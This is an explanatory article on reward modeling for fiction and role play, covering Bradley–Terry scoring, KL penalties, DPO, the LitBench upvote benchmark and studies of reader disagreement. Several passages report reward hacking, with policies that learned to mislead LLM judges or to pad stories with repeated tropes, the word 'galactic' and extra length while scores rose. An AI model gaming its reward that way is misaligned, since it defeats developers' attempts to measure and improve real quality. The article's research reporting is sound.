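# Reward Modeling for Fiction and Role Play

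## How a reward signal is learned, and why fiction has no answer key

Reward modeling means training one model to score the output of another. Companies that build language models use it during post-training, the stages that turn a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant that answers requests. The score replaces a human judgement because it would be too expensive to have a person read every text a model writes during training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes texts, receives scores for them, and is adjusted step by step to earn higher scores.

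Some tasks don't need a learned reward model, because a program can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the right answer or run its code against a set of tests. A request for a story about a clockmaker who finds a letter in her own handwriting has no correct answer for a program to check against. One writer might turn it into a farce about forgetfulness and another into a ghost story, and both may be good. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a collection of story pairs from Reddit, draws the same contrast with mathematics and code, noting that authors who start from one prompt may produce "different yet equally valid stories".

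### From comparisons to a score

When readers mark stories out of ten, their scores are hard to compare because one reader's eight may be another's six. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for using pairwise comparisons in *UniCreative*, a method for training models on creative writing. They argue that an absolute mark is ambiguous without a fixed point of reference, whereas most people can judge which of two pieces is better. A reward model is learned from such judgements in four steps.

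1. A model writes two texts, A and B, in answer to the same prompt.
2. A reader picks the better one, and the developers store the prompt, the chosen text and the rejected text.
3. The developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number, the score r.
4. They adjust the model over many thousands of stored pairs so that chosen texts score above rejected ones.

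The fourth step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each text a hidden strength, e^r, and sets the chance that A wins at A's share of the two strengths combined. Dividing through by A's strength leaves

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimizes the loss

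L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

which is small when the model gave the reader's choice a high probability and large when it did not.

Suppose the ghost story scores 1.2 and the farce 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a reader will pick the ghost story with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If the reader picks it, the loss is about 0.31, and the update pushes the two scores a little further apart. If the reader picks the farce, the loss is about 1.31, and the update pushes the scores in the other direction almost three times as strongly (0.73 against 0.27).

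Only the difference between scores matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and comparisons within one prompt don't show whether a good limerick is better than a good ghost story written for a different prompt.

If 70 of 100 readers choose the ghost story, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two stories' scores is log(70/30) ≈ 0.85, which gives the ghost story a 0.70 probability of being chosen. If the readers split evenly, the best gap is zero, whether half of them prefer each story or all of them find both equally dull and pick at random. The scores don't distinguish these cases, though the difference would matter a great deal to a magazine editor.

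### Training against the score

Once the reward model is trained, the policy generates several texts for a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and an update makes high-scoring texts more likely and low-scoring texts less likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the update depends on how far each text's score is above or below the average for its group.

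Run without a brake, this loop carries the policy towards texts unlike any that readers compared, where the reward model's scores are guesses. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as maximizing

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

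where x is the prompt, y the text, and π the policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this goal has a known form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

If Z is the sum we divide by to make these probabilities add up to one, the goal equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy doesn't affect Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is exactly at π*.

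The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each text by a factor that grows exponentially with the text's score. The effect depends heavily on β. Take two stories that the reference model is equally likely to write, with scores one point apart. At β = 1, the policy writes the higher-scoring story about 2.7 times as often as the other, a 73 to 27 split that happens to match how readers would choose between them. At β = 0.1, the ratio is e^10, or about 22,000 to one, so the lower-scoring story almost disappears even though more than a quarter of readers still prefer it. Rafailov and colleagues give preserving variety as one reason for the penalty.

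Their own contribution, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected texts, with no separate reward model. This works because solving the formula above for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. DPO still relies on the same comparisons and the same rule.

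Either way, the policy is optimized against an imperfect estimate of what readers like. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to observe this. The researchers used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true standard and had it score texts from 0 to 9. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, trained policies against those smaller judges, and then had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' outputs.

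When judges gave a score immediately, the reward in training kept rising while the strong model's scores began to fall. Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring earned very high scores from the strong model too, but they did so by writing in a way that misled judges instead of doing what the user asked. One of these policies, a small model based on Llama-3.1-8B, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, though its writing would hardly have fooled a human reader.

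After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge in the experiment differed much less in how well they matched the strong model on a fixed test set, so a good test result did little to predict what would happen in training. Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty because they had seen no better performance with one. The formula for the optimum is exact, but whether the penalty helps in a given training run has to be tested.

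### Judges, rubrics and clicks

A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, often after reasoning, instead of outputting only a number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces how developers have built such models, first by prompting alone, then by fine-tuning on examples, and then with reinforcement learning. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the reinforcement learning method. The judge reads a prompt and two texts, works through some criteria, and ends with "A" or "B". It earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if not. The labels serve as an answer key for judging fiction, but they record somebody's preferences. Because the reward covers only the final letter, the judge also gets full credit when it picks the right story for irrelevant reasons.

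An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare texts, without special training for the task. In a well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the judge is told to compare two answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore their order and length. The last two instructions are meant to reduce bias. Fein and colleagues cite findings that LLM judges favor longer texts, and Wei and colleagues swap the order of the two texts in half of their training examples so that their judge does not learn to favor a position.

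A rubric, a written list of criteria, narrows the judge's task. One fixed list suits fiction poorly, since a thriller and a wedding toast succeed by different means. Wei and colleagues have their reward model write a new list for each request, which might include atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. The model then compares two of the policy's own texts on those criteria, and the winner earns +2 and the loser −2. Rubrics alone do not prevent reward hacking, however. When Liu and colleagues gave their non-reasoning judges rubrics written by the strong model, the policies trained against those judges still scored poorly when the strong model graded them.

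Engagement signals replace judges with a reward based on what users do. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) notes that Wattpad and Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing collect detailed data on reading and sometimes pay authors by the number of pages people read. A chatbot company can similarly count messages, return visits and thumbs-up ratings. Such data are plentiful and easy to collect, but they record that someone carried on, which doesn't mean that person judged the text to be good.

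### Three claims about fiction

People who doubt that a model can learn to score fiction tend to conflate the claims that literary quality can't be measured, that readers disagree, and that no single reference text exists. These claims have different consequences, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Fein and colleagues cite psychological work from 1982 in which expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poetry and prose. This suggests that quality is at least partly measurable. If it were entirely unmeasurable, readers' choices between stories would look random, and no reward model could predict a new choice better than chance. The experts may have agreed only because they had absorbed the same conventions, but that hardly matters for a reward model, which only has to predict judgements, wherever they come from.

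How much readers agree is a question with a standard yardstick, Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. For example, two readers sort 100 stories into "well written" and "not", and each says "well written" 80 times. Both call the same 70 stories well written and the same 10 not, so p_o = 0.80. Two readers who each said "well written" at random 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the stories, so p_e = 0.68 and κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. For pairwise comparisons with the two stories in random order, chance agreement is about one half, so 75% agreement gives a κ of about 0.5.

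Readers do disagree, but only partly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that preference data in general are not ground truth in the way mathematical labels are. People make these judgements under instructions, under time pressure and from within a culture, and two reasonable annotators may differ. The Bradley–Terry model treats such differences as noise around one true scale, but they often reflect consistent tastes, as when some readers want horror and others want jokes.

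In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model, notably the reader's identity. They proved that when there is hidden context, a model trained on ample data from randomly drawn pairs learns scores that rank texts by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each candidate by its average chance of beating the others.

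Under this rule, adding a weak story can change which of two others scores higher. Suppose 60 of 100 readers rank a ghost story first, a comedy second and a feeble imitation of the comedy last. The other 40 rank the comedy first, the imitation second and the ghost story last. The ghost story beats each rival 60 to 40, for an average of 60%. The comedy loses to the ghost story 40 to 60 but beats the imitation 100 to 0, for an average of 70%, so it gets the higher score. If the imitation is removed, the ghost story wins, even though no reader has changed their mind. Strength of feeling is also lost, because a reader who faintly prefers one story casts the same vote as a reader who detests the other.

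Disagreement makes reward modeling hard because it is unclear whose taste the score should follow, and the mathematics determines this by default. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry reward learning as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for merging many people's interests that nobody chose deliberately, and adds that DPO has the same problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to pull the result their way. Their partial remedy is a reward model that estimates a spread of possible scores for each text instead of one number, which can flag texts that divide people.

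Fiction also lacks a reference text to score against. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference, but two fine stories about the clockmaker may share almost none. Fein and colleagues quote earlier researchers who found such measures useless for open-ended stories. Developers must therefore learn the score from a limited set of comparisons, and a learned score can contain errors that the policy will exploit, which is known as reward hacking. This problem is separate from disagreement among readers. Reward models would still have errors to exploit even if all readers had identical taste. Unlimited comparisons would reduce those errors, but horror fans and comedy fans would disagree as much as before.

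### How much fiction people ask for

Fiction makes up a large part of at least some people's chatbot use. Gupta and colleagues studied 573,453 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public dataset that the Allen Institute for AI gathered between April 2023 and May 2024. The institute offered free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models. Users needed no account but had to agree twice to the publication of their chats. The researchers used a keyword filter to remove conversations that were probably not fiction, then used a language model to label requests for fiction in the opening exchanges of the rest. They defined fiction broadly, including role play and "what if" questions, and found requests for it in 195,271 conversations, or 34%.

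Within that fiction, 49% was fan fiction, which borrows characters or settings from existing works, and 27% was sexually explicit. The two categories overlap, and both figures are probably too low because the model caught only 85% of the fan fiction and 69% of the explicit material in 300 conversations that the researchers labeled by hand. The researchers agreed well with one another, with average kappas of 0.90 for fiction, 0.82 for fan fiction and 0.80 for explicit content. These labels describe what kind of text a user wants, which is easier to settle than whether a story is good. The researchers did not label role play separately, so its share is unknown.

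Two percent of the people who asked for fiction account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues kept one conversation per user, fiction's share of the data fell from 34% to 7.1%. One user began nearly the same scene from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* thousands of times, and that game makes up 11.5% of the fiction.

Other counts differ widely. The programmer Willison (2024) reports that two Washington Post journalists sorted a random sample of 458 WildChat queries and classed 21% as creative writing or role play. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary of OpenAI's usage study, gives 0.4% of messages for games and role play. That category is far narrower than fiction, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that company reports fold erotic conversations into broader headings. Still,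 the gap is a good reason not to apply the one-third figure to chatbot users in general, especially since a free service with no login, on a site for machine-learning enthusiasts, attracts unusual users.

The median opening prompt in the fiction set is 103 words long, often with named characters and a full plot, whereas researchers who test story-writing models tend to use short, generic prompts and mark the results down for cliché. Gupta and colleagues object that readers of romance or erotica may want a predictable story. Among the most active 2% of users who returned for more fiction, 69% of requests were repeats or near-repeats of earlier ones. Some of these repeats probably came from dissatisfied readers trying again until the story came out right, but Gupta and colleagues think many came from readers who enjoyed seeing the same story end differently each time. A company that used repeat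 requests as its reward signal could not tell from the count alone whether readers were dissatisfied or enjoying themselves. The *Doki Doki* user sometimes left a clearer sign by copying part of a reply into the next prompt and building on it.

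## LitBench: Reddit upvotes as a measure of story quality

LitBench uses popularity as its label for story quality. Fein and colleagues at Stanford University released it in July 2025 and published a revised version in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. Its stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise, others reply with short stories, and readers vote on the replies. The forum has more than a million stories, each with a vote count.

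LitBench builds its comparisons by pairing two replies to the same Reddit prompt and calling the one with more upvotes the winner. This is weaker evidence than a true pairwise comparison, because someone who upvotes one story may never have read the other. A story's total also depends on how many people saw it as well as how much they liked it, so the raw counts needed heavy filtering.

### From vote counts to pairs

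The researchers first removed stories with fewer than ten upvotes, because a couple of readers can decide the winner when one story has three upvotes and the other has two. They also removed stories under 50 words, which they judged too short to represent creative fiction, and stories over 2,048 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), or very roughly 1,500 words.

The winner of each pair must then lead by at least a quarter of its own upvote total, so 14 upvotes against 10 passes (29%), but 13 against 10 is too close (23%).

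A story posted earlier has more time to collect upvotes, and may lead only for that reason. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the winner was posted after the loser, so that the winner had less time to gather votes. This filter also removes every pair in which the better story was posted first.

Among the remaining pairs, the longer story won 65.25% of the time. A reward model could do fairly well on such data by counting words, and a policy trained against it would learn to pad its stories. LitBench sorted the pairs into 100 bins by difference in length and discarded pairs until the longer story won as often as the shorter one. If readers do prefer longer stories, this step removes some real preference along with the bias.

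LitBench has 43,827 training pairs, built from 50,309 stories posted before 2023, and 2,480 test pairs, built from 3,543 stories posted in 2023 or later. The date split keeps the test stories out of the training set and makes it less likely that the judges were pretrained on them.

To check whether the filters were worth the lost data, the researchers trained the same one-billion-parameter model on less filtered versions of the training set. With 395,000 pairs and no condition on timing, test accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that met the timing condition but were not balanced for length, it levelled off at 70%, and the model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Both versions did worse than the filtered set, which is less than a twentieth the size of the 1.03 million pairs. The comparison somewhat favors the filtered data because the test pairs went through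 the same filters, so a model that has learned to prefer longer stories loses points whether or not readers share that preference.

### How well models predict the winner

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which a model picks the story with more upvotes, so random guessing would score about 50%. The best reward model, a Bradley–Terry model built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama, reached 78%, and the best generative reward model scored almost the same. The best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%.

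Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts for the judges, three of which explicitly told the judge to predict Reddit upvotes, and chose the prompt that worked best for each family of models. Even with the best prompt for its family, Llama 3.1 8B reached only 58% accuracy as a judge, 20 points below the fine-tuned Llama. Most of the reward model's ability to predict this forum's taste therefore came from the training pairs.

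Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 date from early 2025 and are several generations old. Two newer papers report results on the same test. Wei and colleagues trained their judge, which writes its own criteria before choosing, mainly on LitBench pairs and report 80.7% for the largest version. They mistakenly call the labels expert annotations, and in one place they describe the score as agreement with other LLM judges. But their figures for older judges are identical to those in the LitBench paper, which suggests that their score also measures agreement with upvotes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained general-purpose judges on a mix of 60,000 pairs, some from LitBench. Their best judge reached 69.6%, and six public reward models they tested for comparison scored between 57% and 70%.

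| Judge | Trained on LitBench pairs | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | No | 58% | Fein and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | No | 70% | Fein and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | No | 73% | Fein and colleagues |
| Generative reward model that reasons first | Yes | 72% | Fein and colleagues |
| Bradley–Terry model, Llama 8B | Yes | 78% | Fein and colleagues |
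| General-purpose judge, Gemma 3 12B | As part of a mixture | 70% | Li and colleagues |
| Judge that writes criteria first, Qwen3 8B | Yes | 81% | Wei and colleagues |

Neither of the newer papers tested a 2026 frontier model as a judge, so trained reward models may now outperform prompted models by less, or not at all.

The generative reward model's accuracy fell to 72% when it reasoned before answering. Fein and colleagues suggest that written reasoning adds noise to a judgement about stories. But their model learned to reason by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, which was right on only 70% of the test pairs, so the quality of those explanations may have caused the drop. Reasoning has helped in other work, including *Beyond Correctness* (2025), where judges that reasoned did far better than judges that only output a score.

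### What upvotes reward

Fein and colleagues annotated 50 of their story pairs. The winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humor, with clever punchlines and wordplay. In one, a tyrant queen defeats her opponents through absurd politeness instead of war. In another, written for a prompt requiring a twist ending in 50 words or fewer, a singer bows to thunderous applause and then reaches for the shampoo. Losing stories tended to feel dry or confusing, sometimes because they had too many characters for their length. Some also had bad grammar or were incoherent, but these flaws did not generally distinguish losing stories from winning ones.

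The EACL version adds a statistical check. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a text's numerical representation into a few recurring patterns, and asked a language model to describe each pattern in words. A simple model using only these patterns picked the winner 61.2% of the time. Detailed inner thoughts, stories that refer to themselves as stories, and witty or darkly humorous dialogue all counted in a story's favor. Fein and colleagues take this as evidence that the votes reflect writing quality. The evidence is thin, because the simple model is only 11 points above chance, while the full reward model is 28 points above. The largest weight in the list also counts against sustained first-person narration, which is a matter of taste.

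*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the same forum, tried to separate the parts of preference that people can put into words from the parts they can't. The researchers trained a model on the text of r/WritingPrompts stories and their upvotes. It reached an AUC of 0.79, meaning it scored a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one 79% of the time. The AUC fell towards 0.73 as the researchers removed features that predict votes but have no bearing on quality. They then had language models grade the stories on up to 144 written criteria, such as whether the rhythm holds up when the story is read aloud. A model using only those grades reached an AUC of about 0.67.

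Upvotes are partly predictable from factors unrelated to the writing, and LitBench's 78% may partly reflect the same factors. But the votes also hold information that a long rubric misses, which is a reason to learn from them instead of writing the criteria down. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that all of this extra information is unspoken taste.

Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humor, social dynamics, posting time and an author's reputation can all affect a story's upvote count. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of positive feedback on Reddit, treats a high score as a sign of community approval, not a guarantee of quality. In their preprint, Fein and colleagues also cite reports that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged, and acknowledge that the benchmark reflects those groups' consensus.

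LitBench defends its use of upvotes by arguing that preferences for creative work partly converge. Besides the 1982 finding of agreement among expert writers, it cites the literary canon and the strikingly similar required reading for creative writing degrees at different universities. These examples suggest that literary judgement is more than private whim, but they concern experts and institutions, and institutions copy one another's lists. A separate argument is needed to show that Reddit users converge on the same things, since trained writers and general readers often prefer different prose.

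### The check on machine-written stories

LitBench was meant to contain only human-written stories, but a reward model used in training has to score machine-written ones. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts. They ranked the stories with their Llama reward model and paired the highest-ranked with the lowest-ranked for each prompt. They then recruited 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain, paid them $12 an hour, and collected 10 to 13 opinions on each pair.

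Readers chose the story the model ranked highest 56.4% of the time and the one it ranked lowest 43.6%. The preprint gave 57% and 41%, and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task. Forty pairs with 10 to 13 readers each give 400 to 520 choices, so the standard error would be a little over two percentage points if the choices were independent. The preference is probably real but small.

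The fall from 78% to about 57% is less severe than it looks because the two figures measure different things. The Reddit test compares the model's choices with the verdict of a whole crowd, whereas the 56.4% figure compares them with the choices of individual readers, who are less predictable. If every reader had a 56.4% chance of choosing the model's favorite in every pair, a majority of 11 readers would side with the model about 67% of the time. On that assumption, roughly half of the fall comes from counting individual readers instead of a crowd.

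The result looks even worse because readers compared the stories the model scored highest and lowest out of 64, which should be easy to tell apart. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 56.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of only 0.26, while a gap of one point corresponds to a 73% preference.

An appendix to the EACL paper gives further evidence of poor transfer. Fein and colleagues tested their best reward model on five public sets of writing comparisons, which consist largely of machine-written text and edited drafts. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them, close to chance, and 67% on the fifth. The twists and jokes that distinguish one Redditor's story from another's may not help much in choosing between two competent drafts by the same language model.

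### Using the score as a training reward

A reward model that only weakly prefers better stories can still be useful. A developer who generates 64 stories and keeps the top-scoring one should get slightly better stories on average, and this selection doesn't change the model that writes them. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it does change that model. Random errors in the reward would largely cancel over thousands of updates, but systematic errors would push the policy in a consistent direction, and it would learn them. The human study can't show which kind of error the reward model makes, because readers saw only two stories per prompt, from models that had never been trained against this reward.

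Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on LitBench's prompts, using LitBench's own Llama reward model. The reward kept rising, but the Qwen model's score on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a separate benchmark, peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and fell to 54.8 by the end. A language model grades that benchmark, so the decline doesn't show that human readers would like the stories less, but some of the damage can be detected without a judge. By the end of training, almost all of the Qwen model's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model also mentioned r/WritingPrompts in its private reasoning in 59% of cases, up from 1% at the start.

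A second language model read samples of high-scoring stories during training and listed the bad habits that the reward seemed to encourage. One was a climactic twist in which someone arrives to explain that the hero's guilty act secretly saved many lives. This looks like an exaggerated version of the twists that Fein and colleagues found in winning stories. Another was inflating the stakes, as in a story about a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of a continent.

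The preference for length also returned, despite the balancing. The list describes stories of more than 2,500 words with one epilogue after another. LitBench's filter had removed everything above roughly 1,500 words, so the reward model was never trained on comparisons between stories that long. Balancing the pairs removed the reward for length only at the lengths the pairs covered.

The reward model still learned something useful from the votes. Baldo and colleagues kept the same reward but subtracted a penalty for each listed habit. The policy's benchmark score then peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, still above its best score without the penalties.

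## Trained writers and general readers prefer different prose

LitBench's reward model learned the taste of people who vote on one Reddit forum. How much that matters depends on whether other readers would have voted differently. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed the same pairs of texts to 28 trained writers and 516 general readers. The writers came from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs, the usual graduate training for the country's literary writers. The general readers had college degrees and were recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers preregistered the experiment, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

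### The same excerpts, two groups of readers

Each excerpt imitated one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Margaret Atwood, in up to 450 words. The MFA writers and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received identical instructions: 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of the scene to write. Three MFA writers imitated each author, which produced 150 excerpts, and the study paired each of these with one model's excerpt.

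Readers did not know who had written each excerpt. In half of the comparisons, they chose the excerpt they thought was better written. In the other half, they also saw the author's own version of the scene and chose the excerpt closer to its voice. Three MFA readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair, for a total of 10,920 judgements. The MFA readers had also written the human excerpts, but none judged their own.

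The trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts for writing quality (odds ratio 0.13), while the general readers preferred the models' excerpts (1.82). The trained readers also preferred the human excerpts for closeness to the author's style (0.16), but the general readers' ratio of 1.06 was indistinguishable from no preference.

An odds ratio of 0.13 sounds as if the trained readers chose the machine's text about one time in eight, but they chose it more often than that. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. Every vote for one is a vote against the other, so if readers choose the machine's excerpt with probability s, the ratio is the ordinary odds squared:

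odds ratio = (s / (1 − s))².

This matches a later stage of the experiment, for which Chakrabarty and colleagues report a 58% win rate and a ratio of 1.87. By the same conversion, trained readers chose the machine's excerpt about 27% of the time (a ratio of 0.13), and general readers chose it about 57% of the time (a ratio of 1.82).

In the later stage, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works as ebooks, cut them into passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage, and trained the copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They excluded from training the passages that readers would later see. Both groups now preferred the AI writing. On quality, the odds ratio in its favor was 1.87 for trained readers (58% of choices) and 5.42 for general readers (70%). On style, the ratios were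 8.16 and 16.65.

The fine-tuned models had some advantages. They had trained on authors' whole bodies of work, while the MFA writers worked from 20 samples, and GPT-4o corrected grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned excerpts before anyone judged them. Still, the reversal shows that the trained readers were rejecting a recognizable style rather than all machine prose. Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the prompted stage, the more machine-like Pangram rated an excerpt, the less likely trained readers were to choose it, and clichés accounted for part of that effect. The same signs had little effect on general readers' choices.

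This improvement came from fine-tuning on books, which is imitation and uses no comparisons or reward model. It moved the trained readers from 27% to 58%. However, the models in the prompted stage date from 2024, and newer ones may do better with prompting alone.

### How predictable is one reader's choice?

Readers also disagreed within each group, which limits how well any reward model can predict their votes. In the prompted stage, agreement on quality (κ) was 0.41 among the trained readers and only 0.08 among the general readers.

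To turn κ into a limit on accuracy, suppose that a share p of all readers in a group would choose text A from a given pair. Two readers picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Write d = 2p − 1 for the margin between the two sides, so that a 64 to 36 split has a margin of 0.28. The probability of agreement is then (1 + d²)/2, and averaging over all pairs gives

p_o = (1 + mean of d²) / 2.

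If chance agreement is one half, the formula for κ reduces to 2p_o − 1, and so

κ = mean of d².

Now imagine the best possible predictor. It knows exactly how the group splits on every pair, but it doesn't know which reader is about to vote. It always names the majority's choice, and it is right with probability (1 + |d|)/2. The mean of |d| can't exceed the square root of the mean of d², since the variance of |d| would otherwise be negative. The predictor's average accuracy is therefore at most

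(1 + √κ) / 2.

The predictor's accuracy can reach 64% for the general readers (κ = 0.08) and 82% for the trained ones (κ = 0.41), but only if readers split by the same margin on every pair. If they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the best accuracy is (1 + κ)/2, which is 54% for the general readers and just over 70% for the trained ones.

The argument assumes that readers vote independently and resemble the people whose votes the model will have to predict. It also treats the measured κ as exact, although three trained readers per pair give only a rough estimate. The assumption about chance agreement is a bigger problem. After fine-tuning, κ among general readers was 0.12, which implies a limit of 67%. Yet those readers chose the machine's excerpt 70% of the time, so a predictor that always picked the machine would exceed that limit.

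The likely explanation is that Chakrabarty and colleagues computed κ on the labels "human" and "AI". When readers favor one label overall, they agree more often by chance, and the same κ then goes with more actual agreement. If m is the overall margin between the labels (0.4 for a 70 to 30 split), the limit becomes

(1 + √(m² + κ(1 − m²))) / 2.

| Machine text | Readers | Chose machine text, on quality | κ | Limit if chance is ½ | Limit if κ uses human/AI labels |
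|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained | 27% | 0.41 | 82% | 87% |
| Prompted | General | 57% | 0.08 | 64% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned | Trained | 58% | 0.67 | 91% | 91% |
| Fine-tuned | General | 70% | 0.12 | 67% | 76% |

Trained readers agreed with each other more after fine-tuning (κ rose), even though their overall votes were split more evenly between machine and human writing. This is possible only if they were nearly unanimous on most pairs, favoring the machine in some and the human in others. Fine-tuning had removed the machine's recognizable style, so they were judging individual excerpts.

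LitBench's reward model matched 56.4% of crowd workers' choices among machine-written stories. If those workers disagreed with each other as much as the general readers here did, even a perfect model would have matched only about 65%.

### One score for two groups

A developer who pools both groups' votes and fits a Bradley–Terry model gets one score per text. For a typical pair from the prompted stage, a reward model fitted only to trained readers' votes would score the machine's excerpt about 1.02 below the human one, while a model fitted only to general readers' votes would score it 0.30 above. Each pair drew three trained votes and 19 general votes on quality, so in the pooled data the machine's excerpt wins about 53% of the time and scores 0.13 higher. The pooled model therefore gives the higher score to prose that trained readers rejected nearly three times out of four. If the developer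 had weighted the two groups equally, the machine's excerpt would have won only 42% of the vote. Whoever decides how many readers to recruit from each group therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, which prose is rewarded. Optimization can then turn a small difference in score into nearly uniform output.

Low agreement within a group can have different causes, and votes alone don't show which one applies. If 100 readers split 64 to 36 on every pair, they may all have the same taste but judge carelessly, each picking the better text 64% of the time. Or 64 of them may always prefer plain prose and the other 36 ornate prose. In both cases κ is 0.08, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of 0.58. Careless readers who are asked the same question twice will give two different answers 46% of the time, and no model can predict their individual votes with more than 64% accuracy. Readers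 with settled tastes will repeat their earlier answers, and a model with information about each reader's taste could predict every vote.

Readers may also be nearly indifferent between two answers. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, studied 10,794 votes on subjective requests from LMArena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. The users named a winner 79% of the time. But when two annotators reviewed a random 50 of the pairs, they found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of cases.

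In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) dropped the forced choice. Twenty Malaysian participants accepted or rejected each of three answers to questions about local social life, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three judges. The researchers take this as a sign of coexisting cultural viewpoints that a single winner would hide. But participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted each answer independently and at random with a 65% probability, about 80% of prompts would have had the same result. The 79% figure therefore shows how much a forced choice conceals, but it gives little reason to think that the acceptances reflect stable viewpoints.

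### Two profiles of reader

*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) examines why studies of machine-written fiction contradict each other. It builds a separate model for each of 101 people who had rated stories in five earlier studies. If a person's tastes are stable, a model of their past judgements should predict their later ones. In those studies, business students comparing short film synopses preferred the machine's version 58% of the time, while creative writing students reading comic stories about a fight with a pterodactyl preferred it 23% of the time. Critics preferred GPT-4's writing to the novelist Patricio Pron's 13% of the time, and experts comparing machine stories with fiction from *The New Yorker* preferred the machine stories 2% of the time.

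The researchers described each of the 1,471 texts by 17 measurements, including sentence length, readability, variety of vocabulary, how much the mood varies, the number of themes, and how predictable the words are to a language model. For each pair of texts that a reader scored differently, they recorded the difference in measurements and which text the reader preferred. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the preferred text. How heavily the forest's predictions rely on each measurement gives a rough profile of the reader.

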